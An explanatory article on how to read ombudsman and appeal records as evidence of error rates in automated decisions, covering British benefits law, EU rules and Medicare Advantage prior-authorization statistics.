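# What ombudsman and appeal records reveal about errors in automated decisions

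## How people challenge automated decisions and what gets recorded

Insurers, benefit agencies, banks and social media companies use software to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them. An adverse decision is one that goes against the person (a refusal, suspension, cancellation, debt or removal). Someone who receives one can usually ask the organisation to look again. After that, they can often go to an outside body, which may be an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints, normally free of charge), a tribunal (a specialised, less formal court) or an ordinary court.

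Every challenge to an automated decision leaves some record. Ombudsmen publish yearly counts of complaints, tribunals publish statistics on appeals, and higher courts publish their judgments. Organisations seldom release their own error checks, so these records are often the best public evidence of how their software performs. But the records were designed for settling individual disputes and counting cases, so anyone using them as evidence about software needs to know who wrote them and what the writer had the power to examine.

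The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most state benefits in Britain, told Parliament in March 2025 that it had deployed 58 "automations", of which 38 were still active, and that these had handled 44.46 million claims. The barristers' magazine Counsel, which reports the figures, notes that "automation" can mean AI or any other technology that takes over work a person used to do. The total therefore doesn't show how many claims software decided.

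### One refused claim, step by step

In an invented case modelled on the British system, a cleaner named Ruth applies for a benefit open only to people with small savings. The agency's software compares her application with bank data, finds an account holding £31,000 under her name and date of birth, and refuses the claim. The account belongs to another woman who shares both.

Ruth first gets a notice giving the result, a reason and a deadline for challenging it. In Britain, as Counsel notes, benefit claimants have a right to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, but an explanation can be correct in form and still be of little use. Ruth's notice reads "your savings are above the limit". It does not mention a data match or the account in question. The agency's file probably holds both, but Ruth will not see it unless she asks.

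Ruth then asks for an internal review, in which the organisation that made the decision looks at it again. A different member of staff normally does this, and may reconsider both the facts and the rule and replace the decision. In practice the reviewer starts from the same file. If Ruth writes only that she does not have that kind of money, the reviewer sees an account with her name and birthday on it and may well confirm the refusal. She can still take the case further, though many outside bodies will not accept it until the internal review is over. The review leaves a letter to Ruth and an entry in the agency's case system. The agency may or may not publish a count of such reviews.

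Ruth's external review, a second look by a body outside the organisation, starts at a tribunal. A judge, who in some kinds of case sits with a doctor or another expert, decides the facts afresh. Ruth can bring bank statements that the agency never saw, and the tribunal can find that the £31,000 is somebody else's. Its ruling replaces the agency's decision, and the agency has to pay unless it appeals successfully. The tribunal leaves a thin record, however: a short notice of the outcome, fuller reasons if one side asks for them, and one more case in the published statistics. If the agency concedes in the week before the hearing, there may be no ruling to record.

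If a private insurer had refused Ruth, she would have gone to an ombudsman instead. Ombudsmen's powers differ widely. The UK Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against banks and insurers, decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances. It can weigh the facts and order a payment, and its final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. An ombudsman for government departments usually judges only whether the department behaved properly, by following its own procedures, answering letters and giving reasons. The usual remedy is a recommendation, which the department can legally decline. Such an ombudsman might criticise the agency for ignoring three letters from Ruth without ruling on whose account it was. But many public ombudsmen can also investigate the system behind a run of complaints, demand internal documents and publish their findings, which a tribunal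 hearing a single appeal generally cannot do.

Courts, and the higher tribunals that work much like them, are at the top of the ladder. On appeal they mostly consider points of law. In Ruth's case, a court would accept the tribunal's finding about the account and consider whether the tribunal had read the savings rule correctly and given adequate reasons. In judicial review, a separate route, a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, for instance whether the agency had the power to refuse a claim on a data match without first asking the claimant. If Ruth won, the judge would usually cancel the decision and make the agency decide again, rather than award her the benefit. In Britain and other common-law countries, a higher court's reading of the law, unlike a first-level tribunal's, also binds the courts and tribunals below it, so one judgment can help people who never complained.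 Court judgments have published reasons and are the fullest records on the ladder, but they are also the rarest, because few people have the money, time or legal help to get that far.

### What the software did

Ruth's refusal was an automated decision because software produced it without a person judging her case. The software simply compared two sets of data. *What is ADM?* (2026), a publication on automated decision-making (ADM) by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that it makes no difference under British data protection law whether such a system involves AI. A more elaborate example from the ICO is a car insurer's system that reads drivers' social media posts, sorts the drivers into "safe" and "unsafe", turns the result into a risk score and uses the score to set the premium.

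In an AI-assisted decision, a person decides after a statistical or AI tool has supplied a score, a flag or a recommendation. For example, a loan officer might look at an applicant's credit score and turn the application down. Outsiders find it hard to tell how much of that decision was the officer's, who may have read the whole file or may refuse everyone below a certain score without adding any judgment. The ICO describes a hospital system that sorts arriving patients by predicted urgency, and counts it as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved. If a nurse really reconsiders each patient, the same software is only assisting.

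Software can also select cases for checking and leave the decision to staff. The DWP has such a tool for people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. Counsel describes it as a machine-learning model trained on past fraudulent claims. It gives each claimant a risk score, and staff review those who score above a threshold. If a staff member refuses an advance after seeing that the claimant was flagged, that is also an AI-assisted decision.

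Faults in how claimants are selected are especially hard to find through appeals. A flagged claimant may wait longer or have to answer extra questions, but usually is not told about the selection. The claimant then has nothing to appeal against, and the selection does not appear in appeal statistics. According to Counsel, the DWP's internal fairness analyses found statistically significant differences in whom the model referred, by age, reported illness, nationality and whether the claimant was in a couple.

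### Two meanings of "upheld"

"Upheld" has opposite meanings in ombudsman and appeal records. When an ombudsman upholds a complaint, the person who complained has won, but when an appeal body upholds a decision, the person who appealed has lost. A report that 62% of cases were "upheld" may therefore mean that 62% of people won or that 62% lost, so a reader who moves between the two kinds of record has to check each time.

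The overturn rate, which is the share of decided challenges that end wholly or partly in the person's favour, avoids the ambiguity. It excludes cases that people withdrew or that ended without a ruling, and it counts reducing a £3,000 debt to £2,800 the same as cancelling it. It does not measure the share of all decisions that were wrong, because most people never challenge theirs.

### Legal rights to human review and explanation

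In addition to the stages of appeal, European and British law give people some general rights against automated decisions. These rights do not apply in the United States or Australia, where the right to challenge a decision comes mostly from the law governing the particular benefit or insurance plan.

The oldest of the three is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

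Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a loan refusal falls outside it if a loan officer really exercises judgment. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on the score.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change that *The Data Omnibus*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls a "minor flexing" of the rule. By March 2026 a draft circulating among the member states appeared to have dropped the idea, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed on a common position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate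 with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks produce a law.

Britain kept its own copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". In most circumstances, organisations may now take significant decisions by software alone. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old prohibition still applies, with narrow exceptions, to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

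Under the new British test, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not qualify. The ICO issued draft guidance in March 2026. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the ICO's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

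Both the EU and British versions provide for human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation that made the decision. In the terms used for Ruth's case, this is a right to internal review. Anyone who wants an outsider to look at the facts still depends on whatever ombudsman or tribunal covers that kind of dispute.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right is broader than the GDPR's Article 22 in that it covers decisions a person made using an AI system's output, but narrower in that it applies only to systems the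 Act classes as high-risk, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which would probably exclude the data match that caught Ruth. According to an essay published by the research programme AlgoSoc, the article is unlikely to have much practical effect, partly because of the high-risk restriction and partly because the GDPR already contains a similar right.

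The right in Article 86 formally exists already, because the AI Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026 and the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But an amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For the systems that Article 86 covers, those rules start on 2 December 2027. An organisation that receives a request before then could reply that none of its systems is legally high-risk yet, and it is unsettled whether that reply would succeed.

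### The missing field

When Ruth's appeal is over, it is recorded as one row in a table. A typical row lists the type of benefit, the date, the region and the outcome, but not whether software was used in the decision. If a clerk had refused another claimant after misreading a bank statement, that claimant's successful appeal would be recorded the same way.

Tribunal records may not show that software was involved in a decision, because the tribunal's staff copy what the agency and the claimant send them, and neither may have mentioned it. British law gives the agency little reason to mention it. The Social Security Act 1998 permits computers to make benefit decisions and presumes that people are responsible for how those computers operate, as Counsel explains, so the decision is the department's whether a person or a computer made it. People can also dispute whether a given decision was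 solely automated.

Some organisations do not know whether their own decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about software that screens job applicants. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently. Adding a box for automated decisions to the complaint form would help less if the people filling it in are unsure whether a decision was automated.

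Public registers of government algorithms fill only a little of the gap. Counsel reports that the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had recorded nine automated tools in welfare administration by September 2025, and rated six "low transparency" and three "medium". Such a register shows that a tool exists but cannot show which claims it was used on. The EU's rules for social media platforms are an exception because they require platforms to state whether each removal involved automation.

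Elsewhere, researchers need information from outside the appeal record to link an appeal to a piece of software. Sometimes they know that one system produced every decision of a certain type during a certain period, so any appeal against such a decision is an appeal against the system's output. In other cases, an ombudsman or a court obtained the internal files. If neither is available, researchers can search published rulings for words such as "automated" or "algorithm", but this will miss every case like Ruth's, where nobody involved had reason to use those words.

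## Why the share of appeals won is not the error rate

Even when researchers can tie a set of appeals to one piece of software, the overturn rate is not the software's error rate. The people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency's software denies 10,000 claims in a year. People appeal 1,000 of these denials, an appeal rate of 10%, and win 800 of the appeals, an overturn rate of 80%. The appeals establish that 800 of the 10,000 denials were wrong, which is 8%. This proven floor equals the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate (0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08). A newspaper might report that the software gets four denials in five wrong, but the appeals don't establish that.

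The appeal body confirmed 200 of the 10,000 denials, so at most 9,800, or 98%, can have been wrong. If the appeal body never made a mistake, the wrongful-denial rate (the share of all denials, challenged or not, that should not have been made) is between 8% and 98%. The width of this range always equals the share of denials that nobody appealed, in this case 90%.

Only information about the 9,000 people who did not appeal can narrow the range. If 5% of their denials were wrong, that adds 450 wrong denials to the 800 overturned on appeal, and the true error rate is 12.5%. If 40% were wrong, the true error rate is 44%, though the overturn rate is still 80%.

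A lawsuit in Minnesota shows the same confusion in practice. The defendants are the American insurer UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth, which developed a model called nH Predict. The model compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of six million others and predicts how much nursing or rehabilitation care the patient will need. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that the company knows the model has a "90% error rate". They base this on their belief that over 90% of the denials are reversed through internal appeals or by administrative law judges. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure they took from a study of a different insurance market. If both numbers were right, the appeals would show only that the model's error rate is somewhere between 0.18% and 99.98%.

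What the model does is also disputed. According to The Hospitalist, a naviHealth spokesperson said it was not used to make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it designed the model to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. The case was still open in August, when the patients filed a *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) to stop the company from adding a new defence.

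### Denials, decisions and wrong approvals

The 1,250 wrong denials in the invented example are 12.5% of denials. If the software also approved 90,000 claims that year, they are 1.25% of its decisions. The agency can quote 1.25%, an auditor 12.5% and a campaigner 80%, all from the same cases.

None of these figures includes wrong approvals, because people don't appeal against money they receive. If 3% of the 90,000 approvals were mistakes, the software would have wrongly approved 2,700 claims, more than twice as many as it wrongly refused. The agency could reduce one kind of mistake by making the software stricter or more lenient, but this would increase the other kind, and appeals would show only the change in wrong refusals.

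Wrong awards and wrong denials can both be common even without software. *How Large Are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?* estimates the rates of both for Americans who applied for disability benefits between 1992 and 1996, when officials made the decisions. By its estimate, about 20% of the people who ended up with an award were not disabled, and about 60% of those refused were disabled. The researchers compared outcomes after any appeals with what applicants said about their own health, and assumed that these statements were imprecise but not biased in either direction. If applicants tended to overstate their disabilities, the 60% is too high. The estimate implies that the appeal system left many wrong denials in place.

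### What moves the overturn rate

An overturn rate can change a lot while the software's accuracy stays the same, mainly because people choose whether to appeal. In the example, 800 of the 1,250 people with wrong denials appealed (64%), compared with 200 of the 8,750 people with correct denials (about 2%). If everyone had been equally likely to appeal, the overturn rate would have been 12.5%. Suppose a local advice charity closes and half of the wrongly denied people who would have appealed no longer do. The overturn rate drops from 80% to 67%, and a reader who took it for an error rate would conclude that the software had improved.

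The agency usually cannot appeal its own decisions. Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, point out that the US government cannot challenge its own disability awards in court, so judges see only the cases that claimants choose to bring.

New evidence also produces reversals. Ruth, the cleaner in the earlier example, could win with her bank statements, and the decision to refuse her claim was wrong from the start. Another claimant might win with a medical report on an illness that was not in the file, although the refusal was reasonable given the information the agency had. Both cases count as overturned in the statistics. The second is an error if "error" means that someone didn't get what they were entitled to, but not if it means that the software mishandled the data it was given. A system that never asks for an important document can process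 its data correctly and still deny many people what they are entitled to.

Organisations can also change the rate by conceding appeals. Personal Independence Payment is a British benefit for people with long-term illnesses or disabilities, and officials decide claims after an assessment. According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the department conceded before the hearing in 19% of appeals against initial decisions made between 2021 and 2025, and in 45% of appeals against reviews of existing awards. If a tribunal's published win rate leaves out such cases, an organisation looks better when it concedes the cases it is most likely to lose. Suppose 800 of 1,000 appeals deserve to win and the agency concedes 600 of them. The tribunal hears the remaining 400 and the claimants win 200, a rate of 50%. With the concessions counted as wins, the rate is 80%.

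According to the same statistics, tribunals overturned 3% of initial decisions and 1% of award reviews at hearings. These figures are not error rates, because they leave out appeals the department conceded and decisions it changed on internal review, and the denominator includes people who got everything they asked for.

A default decision, in which the person wins because the organisation did not supply the material needed for review, raises the overturn rate. If a company ignores 300 of 1,000 cases and loses them all, then loses 40% of the 700 it contests, its overturn rate is 58%. The 300 defaults are evidence of how the company handles outside complaints, not of whether its original decisions were right.

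The overturn rate leaves out withdrawn cases. If half of the 200 people who were going to lose in the first example give up after reading the agency's file, the rate rises from 80% to 89%. But some people with good cases also give up, because they are ill or can't face a hearing, and their withdrawals lower the rate.

Finally, the overall share of appeals won can change when the mix of cases changes. Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* reports that in one three-month period, claimants at British tribunals won 64% of Personal Independence Payment appeals but only 48% of Universal Credit appeals. New appeals had risen by 35% for Universal Credit and 4% for Personal Independence Payment. If the mix shifted from three Personal Independence Payment appeals for every Universal Credit appeal to equal numbers of each, the overall share won would fall from 60%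 to 56%, even if the win rate for each benefit stayed the same.

### The Priest-Klein argument

Legal scholars have studied a similar problem in ordinary lawsuits since 1984, when George Priest and Benjamin Klein asked which disputes go to trial and which settle. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) sets out Priest and Klein's argument and reviews four decades of tests.

Priest and Klein imagined every dispute as a point on a line, according to how far the defendant's behaviour departed from what the law requires. Beyond a certain threshold the plaintiff wins, and short of it the defendant wins. Both sides know where the threshold is, but each judges the position of their own case with some error. They go to trial only if the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant by enough to outweigh the savings from settling. In symbols, the condition is

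P(p) − P(d) > (C − S) / J

where P(p) and P(d) are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, C is what a trial costs the two sides together, S is what settling costs them, and J is the sum at stake.

Close cases are more likely to go to trial because the two sides disagree more about the plaintiff's chance of winning. Suppose their readings of a case differ by one standard deviation of prediction error. If the plaintiff's reading falls exactly on the threshold for winning, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance and the defendant sees 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If the plaintiff's reading is two standard deviations below the threshold, the estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, so the two sides have little reason to go to trial. Clear cases therefore settle, whichever side they favour. As both sides get better at predicting, the remaining trials cluster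 around the threshold, with about half on each side, and plaintiffs win about 50% of them however strong or weak claims are in general.

If appeals worked like this, a 50% overturn rate could come from software that was nearly always right or nearly always wrong. But nearly all the studies that Klerman and Lee review found a win rate other than the predicted 50%. The prediction requires both sides to have equal stakes, and it holds exactly only when almost every case settles. About two-thirds of American lawsuits settle, and in other countries often 20% or fewer do. Later models also let one side know more than the other. A defendant who knows the facts settles the cases it expects to lose and fights the rest, so plaintiffs win a smaller share of trials than they would if every case were tried.

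The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better. The best test Klerman and Lee found is a study in which experts read the files of American medical malpractice claims, both settled and tried, and judged whether there had been a medical error. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims without one. An estimate based only on trials would therefore have understated the share of claims that involved an error.

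Whether win rates carry any information at all is less settled. Priest and Klein thought they did not. Klerman and Lee disagree. They cite a study of job discrimination suits in which plaintiffs won less often during recessions, when the researchers expected claims to be weaker. Gelbach (2016) is more doubtful and argues that any win rate is possible even when both sides predict accurately and have identical beliefs.

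The model fits benefit appeals only loosely. It assumes that the two sides can bargain and that both pay for a trial, but an agency that owes someone a benefit usually can't offer half of it, and a tribunal appeal is often free. Most of the sorting happens earlier, when people decide whether to appeal, and someone with a notice as vague as Ruth's can't easily judge her chances. The version with a better-informed defendant seems closer, because an agency has the file and can concede the cases it expects to lose. The original model fits insurers and banks better, since they can offer a customer money to drop a complaint.

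### When the reviewers are wrong

The proven floor assumes that every reversal was correct. Reviewers make mistakes too, and if someone knows how often, a formula can correct for them. Let o be the overturn rate, s the chance that a reviewer overturns a wrong decision, t the chance that a reviewer leaves a right decision standing, and p the unknown share of appealed decisions that really were wrong. Overturned cases consist of wrong decisions that reviewers caught and right decisions that they reversed by mistake:

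o = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (o + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose reviewers overturn 50% of the decisions appealed to them, including 90% of the wrong ones (s = 0.9), and uphold 80% of the right ones (t = 0.8). The share of appealed decisions that are wrong is then p = 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. In 1,000 appeals, 429 decisions are wrong, and reviewers overturn 386 of them. They also overturn 114 of the 571 that are right, for a total of 500.

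The correction also lowers the floor, from 5% to 4.3% if people appealed against 10% of denials. But it can raise an estimate too. With the same s and t, an overturn rate of 80% implies that 86% of the appealed decisions were wrong, because reviewers then wrongly uphold more decisions than they wrongly overturn. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at an overturn rate of two-thirds.

The formula comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the formula to a survey in East Africa. In that survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points,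 so the true figure is very uncertain. Researchers now use the same formula when one AI model grades another's answers, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

It is hard to measure s and t for a tribunal, because experts would have to decide a sample of its cases again, and anyone using the result would have to trust the experts more than the tribunal. Small changes in s or t can also change the answer a lot. In the example above, the answer is 53% if t is 0.95 and 33% if t is 0.7. When s + t is close to 1, reviewers barely distinguish right decisions from wrong ones and the result becomes unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem for AI graders. Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer, such as a negative share, which Edwards and colleagues treat as a sign that the assumed values cannot be right for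 the data.

Reviewers may make mistakes in both directions. Gelbach and Marcus describe a "baseline problem" in American disability cases. Federal judges see only denials that claimants chose to appeal, so a claim that looks weak to an official who sees the full range may look above average to a judge. But judges have far more time per case than those officials, and in about 15% of court appeals the agency asks for the case back because its lawyers can't defend the decision. Gelbach and Marcus conclude that judges probably identify flawed decisions fairly accurately.

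A flawed decision can still have the right result. When a court sends a disability case back to the agency, the claimant has won the appeal but not yet the benefit, and about 66% of such claimants eventually get it. For a rough calculation, Gelbach and Marcus assumed that a quarter of those awards were mistakes, made to get rid of troublesome cases. On that assumption, only about half of successful court appeals led to a benefit the claimant should have had.

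### Audits and full re-examinations

Appeals are the weakest of the three main kinds of evidence about how often a system is wrong, because the people affected choose which decisions to challenge. They can still be the best evidence of what went wrong, since one well-reasoned ruling may expose a fault that affected thousands of people.

A random audit gives a better estimate of the error rate because experts review a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone challenged them. In the first example, if an audit of 400 denials found 50 wrong, the estimated wrongful-denial rate would be 12.5%, give or take about three percentage points, compared with the range of 90 points left by the appeals. An audit can also sample approvals.

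But the result depends on what the auditors count as an error. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide disputes over veterans' benefits, has its own lawyers check a random sample of draft decisions. In the 2022 financial year, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer of its two procedures, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Yet *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress from its audit office, reports that in the four years to 2022 the court that hears appeals from the Board sent back all or part of over 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

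Both figures can be correct. The court sees only the decisions that veterans chose to appeal, and about three-quarters of its recorded reasons for sending cases back concerned poor explanations. In many cases the two sides' lawyers agreed to the outcome without a judge. The Board's checkers counted only "undebatable" errors, and a majority of the team had to agree on each one. The 92% accuracy figure therefore means that the checkers found no undebatable errors in 92% of drafts.

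An earlier version of the Board's checks also did little to improve decisions. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, found from records of nearly 600,000 cases that the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They concluded from internal records that the goal of scoring well on "accuracy" conflicted with that of correcting errors. An audit by people who don't answer to the organisation avoids at least that conflict.

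A full re-examination, which rechecks every decision a system made in some period, is the strongest evidence. It has no sampling error, and it identifies each person who is owed something, including those who never complained. But its accuracy depends on the quality of the check. Staff who reviewed Ruth's refusal using the same bank data would probably confirm it. Both kinds of evidence exist for real systems. Auditors have sampled denials by Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans for older Americans, and officials have re-examined UK child benefit and Michigan unemployment insurance decisions case by case.

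### Was it the software?

Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not show that software caused them. The rules may be unclear, the data may be bad, or staff may have made just as many mistakes before the software was introduced. People made the veterans' and disability decisions described above, and those had high rates of reversal or error. To find out whether software leads to more or fewer errors, researchers need to compare decisions made with it to similar decisions made without it.

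The word "similar" matters because organisations often automate the easy cases first. Suppose software and staff each refuse 10,000 claims, and an audit finds these errors:

| | Simple claims | Complex claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 360 of 9,000 wrong (4%) | 200 of 1,000 wrong (20%) | 560 of 10,000 wrong (5.6%) |
| Staff | 30 of 1,000 wrong (3%) | 1,350 of 9,000 wrong (15%) | 1,380 of 10,000 wrong (13.8%) |

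The software has a lower error rate than staff overall, but a higher one on both simple and complex claims. Its overall rate is lower only because most of its claims were simple.

A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans, so it can test a credit model only on the people it accepted. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever decisions screen people in or out. The problem is worse if the human decision-makers knew things that were never recorded. A loan officer may have refused someone because of a remark in an interview, and a researcher who has only the application form will mistake that person for an ordinary applicant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may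 then support only a range of estimates for how the software compares with people.

A benefit agency has an easier task, because experts can usually work out afterwards whether a claimant was entitled. It could send a random share of new claims to staff who don't see the software's answer, and have the same experts check both sets of decisions without knowing which were which.

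## Medicare Advantage: care refused before treatment

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, and the insurer must cover everything covered by traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. The payment doesn't rise when a member uses more care, so an insurer can increase its profit by refusing expensive treatment.

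Doctors and hospitals must get the insurer's approval before giving certain kinds of care, a step known as prior authorization. Insurers defend it as a check on unnecessary treatment. The fullest national figures are in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), in which the health policy research organisation KFF analysed the insurers' yearly returns to the government. KFF found that 99% of members need prior authorization for at least some services, usually costly ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy.

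Software plays a part in some of these decisions, but by the insurers' account they are AI-assisted at most. A 2024 staff report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations drew on internal documents from the three largest insurers, all of which insisted that final denials had to come from people. At one of them, UnitedHealthcare, a committee voted in April 2021 to approve "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization", which still required a doctor or nurse to verify the evidence. However, according to a later letter from two members of the subcommittee (2026), the investigators described ways in which staff may have been pressured to follow the software's recommendations. The national counts don't record which denials involved software, so they are evidence about insurers' decisions in general.

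### How an appeal proceeds

Suppose a hospital wants to move an 82-year-old man with a broken hip to a skilled nursing facility, where he would get nursing and physiotherapy for a few weeks. The hospital asks his insurer to approve the move. In 2025, insurers had up to 72 hours to answer an urgent request and 14 days to answer any other. If the insurer refuses, the man or his doctor can ask it to reconsider. Nearly all the published overturn rates come from this internal review.

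If the insurer upholds any part of its refusal, it must send the file to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. Since May 2026 the reviewer has been C2C Innovative Solutions, a company under contract to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. According to CMS's guide *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, the reviewer has 72 hours to decide an urgent case and 30 days to decide an ordinary request for treatment. A patient who loses there can appeal to an administrative law judge, then to Medicare's appeals council and finally to a federal court.

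Ruth, in the British example, had to take her own case to the tribunal. A Medicare Advantage member who loses an internal review gets an external one automatically, but has to file the first appeal to get either review.

### What the 2024 appeals prove

Insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed. The proven minimum error rate is therefore about 9% of all denials (0.115 × 0.807), or roughly 380,000 denials.

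No one appealed the other 3.6 million denials, and the 80.7% reversal rate can't be assumed to apply to them. KFF also notes that a reversal may mean either that the insurer should have approved the request at first or that the initial request lacked a necessary document.

Differences between insurers show how much the floor depends on who appeals. Members of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan appealed 1.6% of their denials and won 51% of those appeals, for a floor of 0.8%. CVS Health members appealed 19.9% of their denials. Even if they had won only half of those appeals, CVS's floor would be about 10%, more than twelve times Kaiser's. Kaiser's low floor does not show that its remaining denials were right. Kaiser runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors and insurance staff may settle many disagreements before anyone files an appeal.

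### Why the 67% for 2025 is not a fall

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports an overturn rate of 67% for Medicare Advantage in 2025. This figure comes from a different set of data, which a new federal rule requires insurers to post on their own websites, so the apparent sharp drop from earlier figures may reflect the change in data.

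The 2024 figure covers all insurers and includes urgent and ordinary requests. The 2025 figure covers only ordinary requests at six large insurers with 69% of members, because most insurers left out urgent appeals, which were optional to report. Hospital patients waiting to move to a nursing or rehabilitation facility often need an urgent answer, so the 2025 figure probably omits many disputes about those facilities.

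KFF also had to average the figures differently, weighting each insurer by its number of members, because insurers posted percentages without the number of appeals. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives 900 appeals and overturns 90% of the denials, and the other receives 100 and overturns 40%. The overturn rate is 85% when weighted by appeals but 65% when weighted by membership. The real data have a similar pattern. In 2025 Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser 40%, and Kaiser's members had hardly appealed the year before. Kaiser therefore has little effect on an average weighted by appeals and much more on one weighted by membership.

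There may still have been a real fall despite the 67% figure, but without the counts nobody can check this or calculate a lower bound for 2025.

### Denials of care after a hospital stay

The national totals combine walking frames with care for brain injuries, because insurers have not had to report denials by type of service. In June 2026 a federal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), published two studies of the care patients need when they leave hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term care hospitals, which treat people with several serious conditions for more than 25 days on average, and inpatient rehabilitation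 facilities, which provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. Both provide more intensive and more expensive care than skilled nursing facilities.

Both studies used requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers, which had 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The second study covered about 3,200 requests for long-term care hospitals and 19,400 for rehabilitation facilities, according to Dehoff (2026), writing for an association of care providers. OIG counted denials and appeals but did not have doctors reread the files. It acknowledged that it could not tell from its data which denials were inappropriate, according to Healthcare Dive.

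KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles the rates for all three settings. Multiplying these rates gives the last two columns of the table.

| | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Proven floor, share of denials | Reversed denials, share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 8% |
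| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 7% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 2% |

The 95% overturn rate for nursing facilities drew most of the attention, but the floors are much closer together than the overturn rates because far fewer people appealed a nursing-facility denial. Someone who asked for a place in a long-term care hospital was about four times as likely as someone who asked for a nursing facility to get a denial that the insurer later reversed. Ranking the three settings by that likelihood reverses their order by overturn rate.

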